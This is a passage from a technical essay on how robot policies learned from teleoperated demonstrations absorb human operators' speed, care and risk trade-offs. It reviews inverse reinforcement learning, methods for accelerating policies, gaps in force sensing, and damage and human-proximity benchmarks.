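If the developer knew the operators' aims, the robot could apply them in places the operators never visited. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer such aims from behaviour as a reward function, which gives outcomes or actions a numerical score. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recommend learning from an expert for tasks such as driving, where it is hard to specify how to weigh competing considerations. Arora and Doshi (2021) give the example of using recorded car trajectories to learn "the safety and speed preferences of a typical driver" at a difficult merge.

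The same approach to the glass would start by comparing the time and spill risk at each speed. The fast carry saves 8 seconds but raises the risk of a spill by 9 percentage points. An operator who always chooses the slow carry acts as if avoiding a spill were worth more than 8/0.09, or about 89 seconds of her time. Her choice is consistent with valuing it at 90 seconds, an hour or a year.

Operators whose demonstrations looked the same can make different choices elsewhere if they weigh spills against time differently. Suppose another kitchen offers a longer route that takes an extra 10 seconds and cuts the risk of a spill from 1% to 0.5%. The detour is worth taking only if a spill is worse than a 2,000-second delay. An operator who considers a spill as bad as a 90-second delay would refuse the detour, while one who considers it as bad as an hour's delay would take it.

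Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, describe the general problem that a large set of reward functions can make the observed behaviour optimal. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, this set always includes a reward of zero for everything, under which any behaviour is optimal. Ng and Russell propose rules of thumb for picking a more informative reward, but the chosen reward then depends on the rule as well as the data.

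Demonstrations in different environments can narrow down which rewards might explain the operator's behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that even perfect knowledge of optimal behaviour in one environment does not identify the reward, but that, under a particular model of how people choose, demonstrations in sufficiently different environments do. In the glass example, the developer could record the same operator in the kitchen with the detour.

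This still assumes that she is good at getting what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a "planner" $p$, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and limitations. An observer sees only the behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$, and many pairs of $p$ and $R$ produce the same $\pi$. The same behaviour could come from a person who wants what she does and is good at choosing it, one who wants exactly the opposite and is perfectly bad at choosing, or one who wants nothing and acts from a fixed routine.

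More data wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume complete knowledge of the person's behaviour. They argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't help either, since absurd explanations like these are among the simplest. An observer has to add assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong, and behaviour alone can't supply them.

Operators often have limitations that look like values. Suppose one operator's video feed arrives half a second late. At 0.50 metres a second, the glass is 25 centimetres ahead of where she sees it, so suppose that her fast carries would spill 60% of the time. She carries it at 0.10 metres a second, as the cautious operators do. But for her, going slowly makes sense as long as she considers a spill worse than losing about 14 seconds (the 8 extra seconds divided by the 0.59 reduction in spill probability). If she considers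 a spill as bad as losing 30 seconds, she would choose the fast carry as soon as someone fixed the delay.

A policy trained on the operator's episodes would move slowly even when there is no delay. This might be a good result, but it wouldn't mean that the robot had learned her caution.

A developer could measure the delay, or ask the operator to repeat the task over a better connection. That would probably settle the question in practice, but it adds an assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, that she cares about spills equally in both sessions. Behaviour cloning never separates the operator's values from the effects of the delay.

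### Whether imitation specifies values

The phrase "value specification" is therefore debatable. On one view, a cloned policy has no values and merely reproduces habits. The cup-grasping policy that responded to a picture of a cat with a memorized motion was not comparing outcomes. If the recorded behaviour fits countless sets of values, it also seems odd to say that it specifies any of them.

On the opposing view, the data fix the trade-offs in practice, whatever happens inside the network. A robot that always carries the glass slowly takes 8 seconds longer to lower the risk of a spill by 9 percentage points. The developer settled that trade-off by choosing the data, perhaps without noticing. The theory gives this view some support. In the guarantees that Foster and colleagues analyse, a policy that matches the expert closely enough scores nearly as well as the expert on a reward it never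 observes, and nobody has to work out what that reward is.

The two views predict much the same conduct in familiar scenes, but their predictions differ when the stakes change and the scene still looks similar. If the robot is carrying a glass of red wine over a white carpet, a habit would produce the usual pace, while the operator's trade-off would call for a slower one. If it is carrying a sealed bottle, the trade-off would allow it to speed up, but a habit would reproduce the pace of the most similar recordings, which might be the careful pace for an open glass.

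The evidence from small policies suggests that they learn the operator's habits. However, He et al. used only 30 demonstrations of one task, and they expect that much larger datasets could lead to real generalization. The π0.7 policy already changed its grasp when it folded shirts with unfamiliar arms. This shows some ability to adapt a motion to the robot's body, but not to adapt the level of care to the harm an accident would do. A direct test would change only that harm and keep the scene as constant as possible, which none of these experiments did.

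The phrase "implicit value specification" is accurate if it refers to conduct in situations that the data cover well, where choosing demonstrations has the same practical effect as deciding how much speed is worth. It is misleading if it suggests that the robot will make the same trade-off elsewhere. Even in familiar situations, the demonstrations may not fully determine what the robot does. For example, the direction some policies usually took depended on the random seed.

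### Imitation as a cautious default

Imitation nonetheless has a reasonable safety case. A reward function that leaves something out can encourage extreme behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that scored highly by crashing round in circles without ever finishing the course. Behaviour cloning raises the probability of actions that people took rather than searching for actions that score well, so a strange and destructive shortcut that no operator used should remain unlikely.

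Imitation can also preserve standards that nobody thought to write down. The operators probably didn't sweep plates off the table to make room for the glass, or swing the glass over someone's laptop. A good imitator would avoid both in similar scenes without a rule for each. Imitating people is therefore an attractive starting point for a developer who can't list everything that matters.

How safe it is to imitate human conduct depends on which humans and which conduct the robot copies. Blade-first handovers and the fast carries are human conduct too, and a robot that repeats those carries thousands of times a day will cause many more spills than the operators did while recording 20 episodes. An operator may also have taken a risk because she was watching closely and could stop. The policy copies her motion but may lack her ability to notice trouble.

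Training doesn't always keep the policy close to human behavior either. The average of two safe paths can be a path that no person would take, and small errors can build up until the robot is far from every demonstration. Zhang and colleagues add that a policy that keeps only one of several demonstrated solutions may fail if an obstacle blocks that solution, even though the training data included a workable alternative.

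Even a perfect copy of a human motion can be dangerous in the wrong place. Reaching forward to grasp a cup is harmless when there is a cup, but it could hurt a child whose hand is there instead. A cautious person would stop if she didn't recognize the scene, but ordinary demonstrations contain few examples of stopping for that reason. Developers can add a separate check, as He and colleagues did for a simpler policy that looks up the closest training image and replays its actions. If even that image is too different from what the camera sees, the system raises a warning. Someone still has to decide what the robot should do next, since an abrupt stop might spill a drink it is carrying.

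## Speed: how demonstrated pace carries over to the robot

Pace is the easiest norm of conduct to measure in a demonstration. It is also the one developers most often try to remove, usually because they think operators are slow due to the awkwardness of teleoperation.

People work much more slowly when they teleoperate. In *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026), 16 people did the same eye-surgery exercise by hand and by teleoperation. By the fourth trial, the median time was 37 seconds by hand and 111 seconds by teleoperation. Under teleoperation, the instrument's tip moved at about a quarter of its manual speed, and operators broke the task into 58 movements instead of 16 or 17. In *HAND Me the Data* (2025), two users took over three times as long to record demonstrations on an ordinary robot arm with a virtual-reality controller as to trace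 the motion with their own hands.

The exact ratio depends on what counts as normal speed. The baseline in *TeleDex* (2026), which describes a system for controlling robot hands, is people doing the task directly at the speed they would choose for teaching a robot. Presumably they move faster when they aren't teaching.

Policies keep close to the pace they were shown. *SAIL* (Ranawaka Arachchige, Chen et al., 2025) tested a standard diffusion policy on five simulated tasks, and the policy's successful runs went at 0.97 to 1.08 times the speed of the demonstrations. *VOLT* (Ramirez Sanchez, Evans et al., 2026) notes that robots are often slower than their demonstrators. One reason is that a robot may have to stop while the policy computes its next chunk of actions. None of these studies compares the same task done by hand, by teleoperation and by a trained policy, but together they suggest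 that most of a threefold slowdown in teleoperation would carry over to the trained robot.

### Why operators move slowly

In *DemoSpeedup*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) attribute slow demonstrations mostly to the equipment. They observed that even operators with over 100 hours of practice couldn't move the robot arms as fluently as their own hands. They list blocked views, a lack of touch feedback, delay and the differences between human and robot bodies as causes, but don't measure how much each contributes.

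Other work gives partial evidence. *MoMaGen* (2025) reports that poor depth perception in simulated teleoperation often made operators hesitate just before a grasp, with the gripper almost still. The evidence on touch is mixed. In *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (2026), handing over a cup took 98 seconds with virtual-reality controllers, 89 with GELLO (a small copy of the robot's arm) and 77 with FACTR, a similar device that adds force feedback. But folding a towel took 179 seconds with GELLO and 198 with FACTR. The devices also differ in other ways, so these times don't isolate the effect of touch.

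Pauses to think seem to shrink with practice. In the eye-surgery exercise, the gap in completion time fell by about 27 seconds with each further trial, and the gap in the number of movements fell by about 14, but the gap in speed did not detectably change. The operators apparently learned to stop less often but not to move faster. The remaining slowness could have come from the device or from the operators being careful.

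Deliberate caution is the most important cause of slow demonstrations here, and the least measured. Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues state that experts demonstrate "slowly and cautiously to avoid mistakes", and Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2026) say the same in *RePace*. Another group of researchers mainly blames bad equipment, yet all of them speed the demonstrations up. An operator might be cautious only because a failed episode wastes her afternoon, or because she doesn't want to break the plate. The two motives can produce identical recordings, as can the delayed video feed and the careful operator described earlier.

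### Pauses and idle frames

A pause in a demonstration can make the robot stall as well as slow it down. Suppose an operator stops for two seconds above a cup while the system records 15 frames a second, which adds 30 nearly identical images to the recording. In 29 of them the next action is to stay still, and in the last it is to descend. A policy whose only input is the current image has no information about how long the robot has been waiting. If it imitated these frames perfectly, one step at a time, the robot would start to descend with probability 1/30 at each step. It would wait two seconds on average, but in about one run in 20 it would wait more than six. Under a policy that always chose the most common action, it would never descend. Action chunks reduce the problem, since a chunk can contain both the end of the pause and the start of the descent, but they don't remove it.

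*Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) found that 84.9% of one policy's failures on a set of two-armed tasks involved idling, where the policy gets stuck, typically near states that need precise actions. The policy's predictions varied much less while it was idling, so it was repeating small movements rather than switching between different plans.

DROID probably contains many pauses, some from operators repositioning their hands. Its ten longest episodes, which Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues used to test their software, each have over 3,500 frames, which is nearly four minutes at DROID's recording rate.

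Filters for idle frames usually set a threshold on movement. Two projects have published the rules they used to filter their own task data, rather than DROID. *MoMaGen* discards a five-step interval if no joint position changes by more than 0.001 between its ends. *SCAP* (2026), a paper on pretraining the action part of a VLA, discards a step if every joint turns by less than 0.0001 radians and the gripper's width changes by less than 0.1 mm. It applies this rule throughout each episode, sets no minimum length for a pause, and makes no exception for frames around the opening or closing of the gripper.

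Both rules delete frames where the robot is still but keep slow movement. Deletion also changes what the policy learns from the remaining frames. In *SCAP*, each action target becomes the next frame that survived the filter, which may have been recorded several seconds later, so a chunk of 32 targets no longer covers a fixed amount of real time. If the operator had waited for a hanging object to stop swinging, the filtered episode would show the robot continuing immediately.

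When the researchers who studied idling filtered out small actions and made the policy execute 40 steps before predicting again, the pauses went away, but task success sometimes fell. Some small movements are fine adjustments that the task needs.

### Running faster than the demonstrations

A developer can speed up a policy when it runs or speed up the demonstrations before training. Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues compared the two on a real arm. When the robot skipped some of the actions in each predicted chunk, success fell as the speed rose, partly because the camera images changed more between predictions than they had in training. The researchers also trained a new policy on demonstrations with frames removed. This gave faster runs, but keeping only one frame in four sharply reduced success. The robot missed the cup it was meant to grasp, or knocked over one it was meant to push.

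SAIL, a system for speeding up policies as they run, shows how much else has to change:

1. The policy learns to predict the positions the arm reached in the demonstrations rather than those the operator commanded. Teleoperation controllers are often soft, for the operator's comfort, so the arm lags behind its commands, and the lag changes with speed. On one simulated task, going back to commanded positions cut the success rate by 55%.
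2. A stiffer, "high-gain" controller follows these positions more closely.
3. The software encourages each new chunk to continue the previous one smoothly, unless the arm has drifted too far from its planned path for the old chunk to be a useful guide.
4. The robot slows down where the demonstrated path is complicated or the gripper is about to open or close.
5. A lower limit on the time per step keeps the robot from running out of actions while it waits for new ones. If sensing and computation take 0.2 seconds and a chunk has eight usable steps, each step must last at least 25 milliseconds, so a policy trained at 20 steps a second can at most double its speed.

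In simulation, SAIL lifted a block at four times the demonstrated speed without a failure, but on a more precise task it gained only 18% in speed. On seven real tasks it ran 1.8 to 3.3 times as fast as the demonstrations, with success rates from 30% for folding cloth to 100% for a baking task. It beat a naively accelerated policy on six of the seven. The real-robot comparison had ten runs per task and no normal-speed policy, so the results don't show how much the extra speed reduced the success rate.

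DemoSpeedup changes the demonstrations instead. It trains an ordinary policy on the original data and samples many actions from it at each recorded frame. If the samples agree closely (low entropy), the method treats that part of the task as requiring precision. If they vary, it treats the operators' movement as casual and removes more frames. On a real two-armed robot, a policy that sorted bottles succeeded in 31 of 40 attempts, up from 29, and the time per attempt fell from 57 seconds to 20. Successes at putting a pen in a cup rose from 16 in 30 attempts to 24. Guo, Xue and colleagues suggest that shorter episodes leave fewer decisions in which errors can compound, so some of the operators' slowness probably did harm. One type of policy detached a wire from a toy bomb about a quarter of the time at either speed.

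Agreement between operators is an imperfect sign that a movement needs care. Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues tested SAIL's and DemoSpeedup's criteria on a robot carrying a tower of loose wooden blocks. SAIL's criterion marked the whole transfer as safe to accelerate because the path was straight, while DemoSpeedup's switched back and forth. The tower fell apart with both. Their own method, VOLT, gives the video to a vision-language model, which identified the risk of collapse and labelled the transfer "maintain-speed". Even so, the researchers sped up "maintain-speed" segments on this task by removing every second frame, and they removed three in four frames from the rest. Across five tasks, VOLT roughly doubled the robot's speed with similar or better success.

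RePace, a later method, chooses a speed for each short window of a demonstration. It calculates how speed factors of 1, 1.5 and 2 would affect the training data, and a language model chooses one factor using the recorded motion and a description of the scene. Lee and colleagues compared RePace with the earlier methods, using the same pretrained VLA for all of them.

| Training data | LIBERO (simulated): success, steps | RoboCasa (simulated): success, steps | Stacking cups (real): success, seconds |
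|---|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 97.5%, 151 | 68.1%, 310 | 71.9%, 41.6 |
| Uniform speed-up | 84.6%, 94 | 60.8%, 191 | 62.5%, 26.8 |
| DemoSpeedup | 82.4%, 97 | 57.8%, 210 | 53.1%, 32.0 |
| VOLT | 79.0%, 87 | 56.7%, 172 | 59.4%, 31.4 |
| RePace | 92.5%, 96 | 64.4%, 214 | 68.8%, 21.4 |

The times cover only successful runs. In both simulations, speeding everything up by the same factor led to more successes than DemoSpeedup or VOLT, which suggests that their ways of finding safe segments don't transfer reliably to new tasks and policies. Lee and colleagues adapted the rival methods themselves, so the comparison may favor RePace. Even so, RePace cut the time on LIBERO by 36% while the failure rate roughly tripled, from 2.6% to 7.6%.

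Other successors use different signals. *RoboPace* (2026) computes the fastest timing that the robot's joints allow for each chunk and uses a learned predictor to mark points where contact matters. *EgoSpeedUp* (2026) copies the tempo of human hands in each phase, although a hand can feel contact that the gripper may not. *TempoVLA* (2026) lets a user set the speed, as π0.7's speed labels also do.

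### What slowness may have protected

All these methods search for places where moving faster would make the task fail. Suppose an operator slows down as the arm passes a colleague's elbow. The path is straight, the gripper stays closed, and the task would succeed at any speed. SAIL's criteria would mark this stretch for acceleration, and DemoSpeedup's would too if the operators' paths varied. A vision-language model might detect the colleague, but VOLT prompts it to identify which subtasks need precision or dexterity. RePace accounts for obstacles and clearance, and it keeps more of the original frames in tight spaces. However, it prompts the language model to start from the highest speed and slow down only if the extra detail matters for the movement.

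RePace, VOLT and DemoSpeedup also set the pace before training, based on the recorded scene. If the space above the table was empty during the demonstration, the policy learns to cross it fast, even though someone may be leaning over the table when the robot is at work.

Doubling the speed of an arm quadruples its kinetic energy and halves the time a person has to move away. It also doubles how far the arm travels before the policy receives its next observation, unless the developer shortens the action chunks, as Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues recommend. Stiffer controllers add another risk. A simple position controller pushes in proportion to the distance between the arm and its target, so at the same distance, tripling the gain triples the force on an unexpected obstacle. SAIL did worse than the naive policy at wiping a board, and Ranawaka Arachchige and colleagues suspect that its stiff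 controller was poorly suited to sustained contact. DemoSpeedup needed a higher gain in the gripper because some grippers couldn't move fast enough, and the higher gain may also have made them squeeze harder.

The main evaluations of SAIL, DemoSpeedup, VOLT and RePace report success, time and combinations of the two, and SAIL adds measures of smoothness. None of them measures contact force, damage or near misses. SAIL's main score penalises all failures equally, and RePace's efficiency score counts a failure only as lost time, so neither score distinguishes a smashed cup from a missed grasp. The papers mention harm in passing, including collisions with other cups, dropped fruit, spilled water and a simulated can that the robot threw out of its workspace. But a robot that put a glass down twice as hard without breaking it would count as a faster success. A better test would run the same task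 at several speeds and record contact force and the closest approach to nearby objects, including in successful runs.

Developers don't need to keep every slow demonstration. Much of the slowness probably comes from poor equipment, and a faster robot is more useful. An explicit speed limit near people would also protect bystanders more reliably than a habit the policy happened to pick up. The danger is that developers could remove the habit without adding the limit, which is easy to do when nobody recorded the slowness as a safeguard.

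### Tasks that operators can't demonstrate

*Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate* (Song, Mittal and Jain, 2026) is largely about slowing the operator down. It uses three tasks that operators almost never completed by ordinary teleoperation: carrying a plate of eight loose tomatoes with two arms, handing over a marker and standing it upright, and pouring wine. The "beyond" in the title refers to the robot's success rate, which is higher than that of the demonstrations.

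The GLIDE method gives an AI coding agent the teleoperation code and a description of the task. The agent lists likely failures and writes "guardrails", rules that adjust the operator's commands before they reach the robot. After every ten episodes, the agent studies the recordings and revises the rules.

Many of the resulting rules limit speed. While the robot carries the plate, it may move at most 24 centimetres a second sideways and 5.5 vertically, and it must keep its two grippers nearly level. For the marker, the first limits got in the operator's way, so the agent relaxed them. The marker then kept toppling at release, so the agent added a slow, separate release stage in which the gripper holds its pose for 0.55 seconds. An idle-frame filter might well delete the motionless part of that stage.

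With the final guardrails, operators succeeded in 70% of attempts with the plate, 90% with the marker and 90% with the wine, compared with 0%, 10% and 0% without guardrails. With rules that experts wrote by hand, the rates were 20%, 60% and 60%. Song and colleagues picked the final version by success rate alone. For the plate, they chose a version that had 70% success and kept 6.7 tomatoes on the plate on average, though the first version had 60% success and kept 7.4. With ten attempts each, the difference could be chance.

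The researchers then trained policies on the adjusted commands, so the limits were built into the demonstrations. When run without guardrails, a policy trained on ordinary teleoperation kept an average of 0.1 tomatoes on the plate, while one trained on all the guarded episodes, including failures, kept 3.5 but never completed the task. With the guardrails on, the second policy kept 6.3 and succeeded in seven out of ten runs. It had learned some steadiness from the data, but not enough to complete this task without the explicit rules. While the robot is moving, those rules use only its joint and gripper readings, so they can't detect a rolling tomato or a person's hand.

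## Care and risk in ordinary demonstrations

Care is much harder to infer from a demonstration than speed. Most large datasets don't record how hard the robot pressed, and they rarely record whether something broke or who was standing nearby. A policy can still learn careful or careless behavior from such data, but a developer may not be able to tell which by reading it.

### Force and touch in the recordings

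Khazatsky and colleagues list no force, torque or touch readings among the signals in each DROID episode, but NVIDIA's version of the dataset includes motor torques, which carry some information about force. Pressing on a table changes the load on the motors, so an analyst could subtract the torque the arm needs to move and support itself, and estimate the contact force from the rest.

The arm's motor torques would not reveal a crushing grip. Two fingers squeezing a glass push in opposite directions, so their forces cancel and the arm's motors carry the same load however hard they squeeze. A force sensor at the wrist would miss the grip for the same reason. The version of DROID prepared for training also leaves the torques out, so a policy trained on it never receives them.

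Contact sensing in Open X-Embodiment varies with the lab that contributed the data. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026), a survey, classes it as "mixed" and concludes that force and touch measurements are not yet standard in large robot datasets. *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025) similarly reports that most public datasets offer only images and the robot's own state, though its own dataset includes readings from gripper sensors that measure force both into and along an object's surface. According to *Towards Forceful Robotic Foundation Models* (2025), the largest real-robot dataset with touch sensing at the time had 26,866 trajectories, less than 3% of the size of Open X-Embodiment. The same survey suggests that it may be too early to collect much more such data, because no sensor or collection method has proved clearly better than the others.

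### How video and positions hide force

Suppose a robot wipes a table with a firm pad. Its controller has a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre, so it pushes with 5 newtons for each centimetre between the commanded position and the actual one. One operator steers the hand towards a point 1 centimetre below the table's surface, and another towards a point 6 centimetres below. The table stops the hand at the same height both times, so the video and the recorded positions look the same. But the robot presses with 5 newtons for the first operator and 30 for the second, roughly the weight of a three-kilogram object.

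The operators' commands still differ, and DROID stores commands as well as the positions the arm reached. A policy trained to predict commands can therefore learn to press hard, but one trained to predict reached positions cannot distinguish the two wipes. SAIL, the system described earlier for running policies faster, uses reached positions, which might be another reason it wiped a board poorly. Even the commands are hard to interpret without knowing the controller's stiffness, which differs between robots. With a controller four times as stiff, the second operator's command would produce 120 newtons.

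Grippers have the same problem. When an operator commands a gripper to close completely on a glass, it stops at the width of the glass, and the recording shows the same width whether the hold is light or dangerous. Soft objects reveal more about the force because they visibly deform, but not always enough. *FACT* (2026), which trains a model on human touch data, notes that similar-looking states, such as a held fold or a threaded lace, can need very different forces.

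A hard landing leaves better evidence. DROID's frames are 67 milliseconds apart, so a glass descending at 20 centimetres a second moves about 13 millimetres between them, and an analyst can estimate its speed just before contact. But the impact may last only a few milliseconds, so a camera would probably miss the most forceful part.

### Whether touch data make robots gentler

Researchers who add touch data to demonstrations mostly want robots to succeed more often. *TacClip* (2026), which describes a clip-on sensor for people's bare fingers, argues that demonstrations that record only video or motion can omit forces that are central to success. *RoboMIND 2.0* says touch data has significantly improved success rates on real tasks. Evidence that touch data also reduces breakage or contact force is hard to find.

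Touch data may not make a policy gentler, because they record how hard operators squeeze, whatever their reasons. If operators grip a carton more tightly than necessary, a policy with touch sensors has better information for gripping it just as tightly. It may also drop fewer cartons, which would be a different kind of safety gain.

Touch data make rough handling measurable. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey, describes SoftVTBench, a benchmark that records touch images from both fingers 20 times a second and compares them with a detailed physical model of how the object deforms. The benchmark can detect slipping and excessive compression in runs that are counted as successes.

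### Hazards and people in DROID and Open X-Embodiment

No published audit appears to count fragile objects, hot or sharp tools, bystanders or unsafe episodes in either dataset, though methods for a partial audit exist. To show how diverse DROID's data were, Khazatsky and colleagues used a language parser to extract verbs and objects from its instructions, and a vision-language model to sort its scenes into types such as home kitchens and bathrooms. The same parser could count knives, wine glasses and kettles.

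Unsafe conduct would be harder to count. The instructions rarely mention it, and the diversity analysis used a single random frame from each episode, which would usually miss the moment when something falls. An auditor would have to review whole videos, probably with software that flags likely accidents for a person to check.

DROID almost certainly contains some hazards. Its collectors worked in real kitchens, and one task used to test the trained policies was to pour lentils into a pan and turn on the stove. Some failed episodes presumably include spills and breakages, but the failure label doesn't include the cause.

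The project's documentation mentions blurring faces in the raw videos, so people also appear in some of the footage. But the collection rules count an operator in view of the camera as a mistake, so if an operator slows the arm as it passes her own shoulder, the recording shows the arm slowing without showing the shoulder it slowed for.

In *HABIT*, a dataset of robots working beside people, Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) point out that a policy can't learn to respond to a cue its cameras don't show. They also say that developers usually collect large datasets, including DROID, with only the robot acting in the scene.

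### Whose risks operators guard against

One can infer from this whose safety ordinary demonstrations reflect, although no source measures it directly. Operators have obvious reasons to protect the robot, which the lab needs the next day, and the objects, which someone would have to replace. They can protect themselves by releasing the trigger that keeps the arm moving. Colleagues in the room presumably know to keep their distance.

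An operator in this setting rarely has reason to show what a robot should do when a toddler reaches for the gripper or a dog runs under the table. The demonstrations therefore probably convey a norm of looking after equipment while a competent adult supervises. In a home there may be no such adult. The policy has few or no examples of how to respond to a child, so it may continue the motion that fits the rest of the scene, even though it hasn't learned to disregard children.

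Developers can't record the missing cases because, as Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ROBOSHACKLES*, nobody could safely or ethically collect footage of robots injuring people. They instead took opening frames from DROID videos, used an image-editing model to add a hazard, such as a knife beside a hand, and used a video model to generate what might happen next. They then trained one robot model on 6,000 of these clips, with "don't move" as the correct action, and 6,000 ordinary clips. After this training, the model produced an unsafe action in 9.7% of dangerous test scenes, down from 98.9%.

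This test didn't involve a moving robot. It counted any action above a small threshold as unsafe, so a model that drew the robot's arm back from the hand would fail. The test therefore measures whether a model outputs almost no motion when given an edited picture.

### How OopsieVerse scores damage

Objects are easier to study than people, because a simulator can break as many as researchers like. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, add a damage score to two existing simulators and provide 32 household tasks, most of which have a tempting shortcut that risks breaking something. Every tracked object starts with 100 health points, and so does the robot. At each step of the simulation, an object loses

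$$d = \Lambda \max\left(\alpha F_{\parallel} + \beta F_{\perp} - E,\; 0\right)$$

points to mechanical damage. $F_{\parallel}$ is the contact force along the direction in which the object is accelerating, which captures knocks and drops. $F_{\perp}$ is the remaining force, which captures squeezing and steady pressure. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how sensitive the object is to each, $E$ is the load it can bear unharmed, and $\Lambda$ sets how fast damage grows beyond that.

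For a wine glass, $\alpha$ is 1, $\beta$ is 0.5, $E$ is 15 and $\Lambda$ is 100. With forces in newtons, the glass can withstand a knock of 15 newtons or a steady squeeze of 30. A knock of 15.5 newtons takes away 50 points in one step, and a knock of 16 destroys the glass. A coffee cup has a threshold of 150 and loses only one point for each unit above it. Similar formulas penalize heat beyond an object's limit and water on things like laptops.

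Balaji and colleagues set these numbers by hand, including how fragile a wine glass is, and describe the result as an approximation. The score is thus an explicit safety specification for objects and the robot, but not for people.

### Damage by trained policies

Balaji and colleagues tested NVIDIA's GR00T, a VLA, without fine-tuning it further for their tasks. A safe completion here means finishing the task without any damage.

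| Task | Completed | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Attach camera to tripod | 8% | 4% |
| Open microwave door | 92% | 4% |
| Pick up scrubbing brush | 28% | 8% |
| Ignite wood | 60% | 0% |
| Open single door | 92% | 32% |
| Turn on microwave | 92% | 12% |
| Move item from counter to microwave | 20% | 20% |
| Turn on stove | 88% | 8% |

On average, the model completed 60% of its runs, and 11% of all runs safely, so more than four in five successes involved some damage. The paper reports 30 runs per task, but the per-task percentages are all multiples of four, which would fit 25 runs. On the last four tasks, π0 completed 17.5% of its runs, none of them safely.

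The absolute figures depend on hand-set thresholds, and Balaji and colleagues don't report how the results would change with looser ones. Some of the damage may be to the robot itself, such as when it strains against a door. GR00T's developers train it on more than teleoperation data, so its roughness can't be attributed entirely to operators. Still, a policy that opens the microwave nearly every time and almost always damages something would score very well on an ordinary benchmark.

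A second experiment traces damage back to the demonstrations. Operators teleoperated a simulated robot through five tasks, including lifting an egg and shelving a cereal box among bottles and glasses. They saw live health bars for the objects in half the episodes and only the usual video in the rest. The paper gives inconsistent counts of these demonstrations, but its most detailed table lists 30 to 45 per task for each condition. The researchers then trained small policies on different parts of the data.

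The policy trained on all the wiping demonstrations always finished the job, but only 35% of its runs were safe, meaning that every object kept more than 95 health points. Across the tasks, policies trained on episodes with health bars were substantially safer, and so were policies trained after the researchers deleted damaging episodes or the moments just before damage.

The health bars showed operators damage they might otherwise have missed, such as a bottle falling behind furniture. Some of the rough handling in the other episodes was therefore probably due to the interface rather than indifference. The simulation may also exaggerate how careless operators are, since a virtual bottle costs nothing to replace.

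In a separate test, the researchers trained a policy on 25 safe and 25 unsafe demonstrations of moving a glass of water. The policy completed every run, but only 20% were safe, compared with about half if it had reproduced the mixture. This type of policy can produce only one cluster of actions in a given situation, so it may have blended safe paths with unsafe ones. Further training with a penalty for damage raised safe completion to 100%.

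Some of the improvement carried over to a real arm. The researchers compared a policy trained on the filtered episodes with one trained only on episodes recorded without health bars. Each policy did 20 runs across shelving and pouring. The first completed 13 runs safely and behaved unsafely in 3, while the second completed 1 safely and behaved unsafely in 15. They completed about the same number of runs when unsafe completions are included. Because the filtered set also included episodes recorded with health bars, the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from filtering. Both policies received the objects' positions directly, so they didn't have to find a fragile bottle in a camera image.

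Filtering worked better here than in the earlier glass example, where deleting every spill barely reduced the share of fast carries, probably because the risky behaviour here more often causes visible damage. Pushing a box towards a row of bottles often damages one immediately, so deleting those episodes removes much of the risky behaviour from the data, whereas most fast carries did no damage and were kept.

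### Robots that work beside people

*HARP-Bench* (Zhou, Zong and colleagues, 2026) puts animated people into simulated manipulation tasks. Some hand over objects or interrupt the robot, and others do unrelated work nearby. The demonstrations came from scripts and a motion planner, so the results provide little evidence about teleoperators' habits.

Even so, they show that a policy's success rate is a poor guide to its safety around people. π0 had the highest success rate of the four learned policies, at 19%, but ACT, at 10%, was the safest on all three measures. ACT still hit a person in 10.2% of episodes and spent 8% of the time within 10 centimetres of one. A policy that gets less done may also have fewer chances to hit anyone, so ACT wasn't necessarily better at avoiding people.

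HABIT provides the closest test with real teleoperation. It has 164 hours of demonstrations in which a person shares the workspace with a two-armed robot. For tasks that don't need a human partner, Song and colleagues also recorded the same operator in the same setting with nobody else there. They fine-tuned two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.6, on each kind of data. In the task they analysed for collisions, both models collided with the person much less often after training on demonstrations that included a person.

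However, having a person in the scene wasn't enough. In an early version of a waste-sorting task, the operators stopped the arm when the person approached, and the policy trained on those demonstrations often hit the person. A stationary arm can still be in someone's way, and a pause gives the policy little movement to imitate, though stopping probably seemed cautious to the operators. After the researchers told operators to pull the arm back instead, the policy learned to move away from an approaching person. A rule that equates safety with not moving, as in ROBOSHACKLES, would have favoured the original demonstrations.

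The instruction to retreat was an explicit decision about whose safety comes first, and the operators then turned it into data. Only ten operators took part, all in a single environment, and they followed a set order of subtasks. The robot passes the safety test as long as it doesn't touch the person or something the person is holding, so a gripper that stopped a centimetre from someone's face would pass.

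## Selecting demonstrations to raise task success

Developers can change what a policy learns by choosing which existing demonstrations to train it on. Most research on this choice aims to help robots complete more tasks. It started from the finding that some operators' demonstrations make much better training data than others'.

In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) measured how demonstration quality affects task success, using robomimic, a benchmark of mostly simulated tasks. Six people each recorded 50 demonstrations of a task by teleoperation. Two were experienced (the "better" group), two were adequate ("okay") and two were inexperienced ("worse"). In a task that involved placing a square nut on a rod, policies trained by plain behaviour cloning succeeded 58.7% of the time with the better pair's data,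 27.3% with the okay pair's and 22.0% with the worse pair's. The lower-quality demonstrations also took longer. Success meant finishing the task within a time limit, so the comparison could not show whether the slower operators were gentler.

Adding the worse pair's data to the better pair's data lowered the plain policy's success rate from 58.7% to 46.7%, but raised the success rate of a policy with a memory of earlier observations from 66.0% to 73.3%. So a demonstration's usefulness depends partly on the policy that learns from it, and the operator's skill is only a rough guide to that usefulness.

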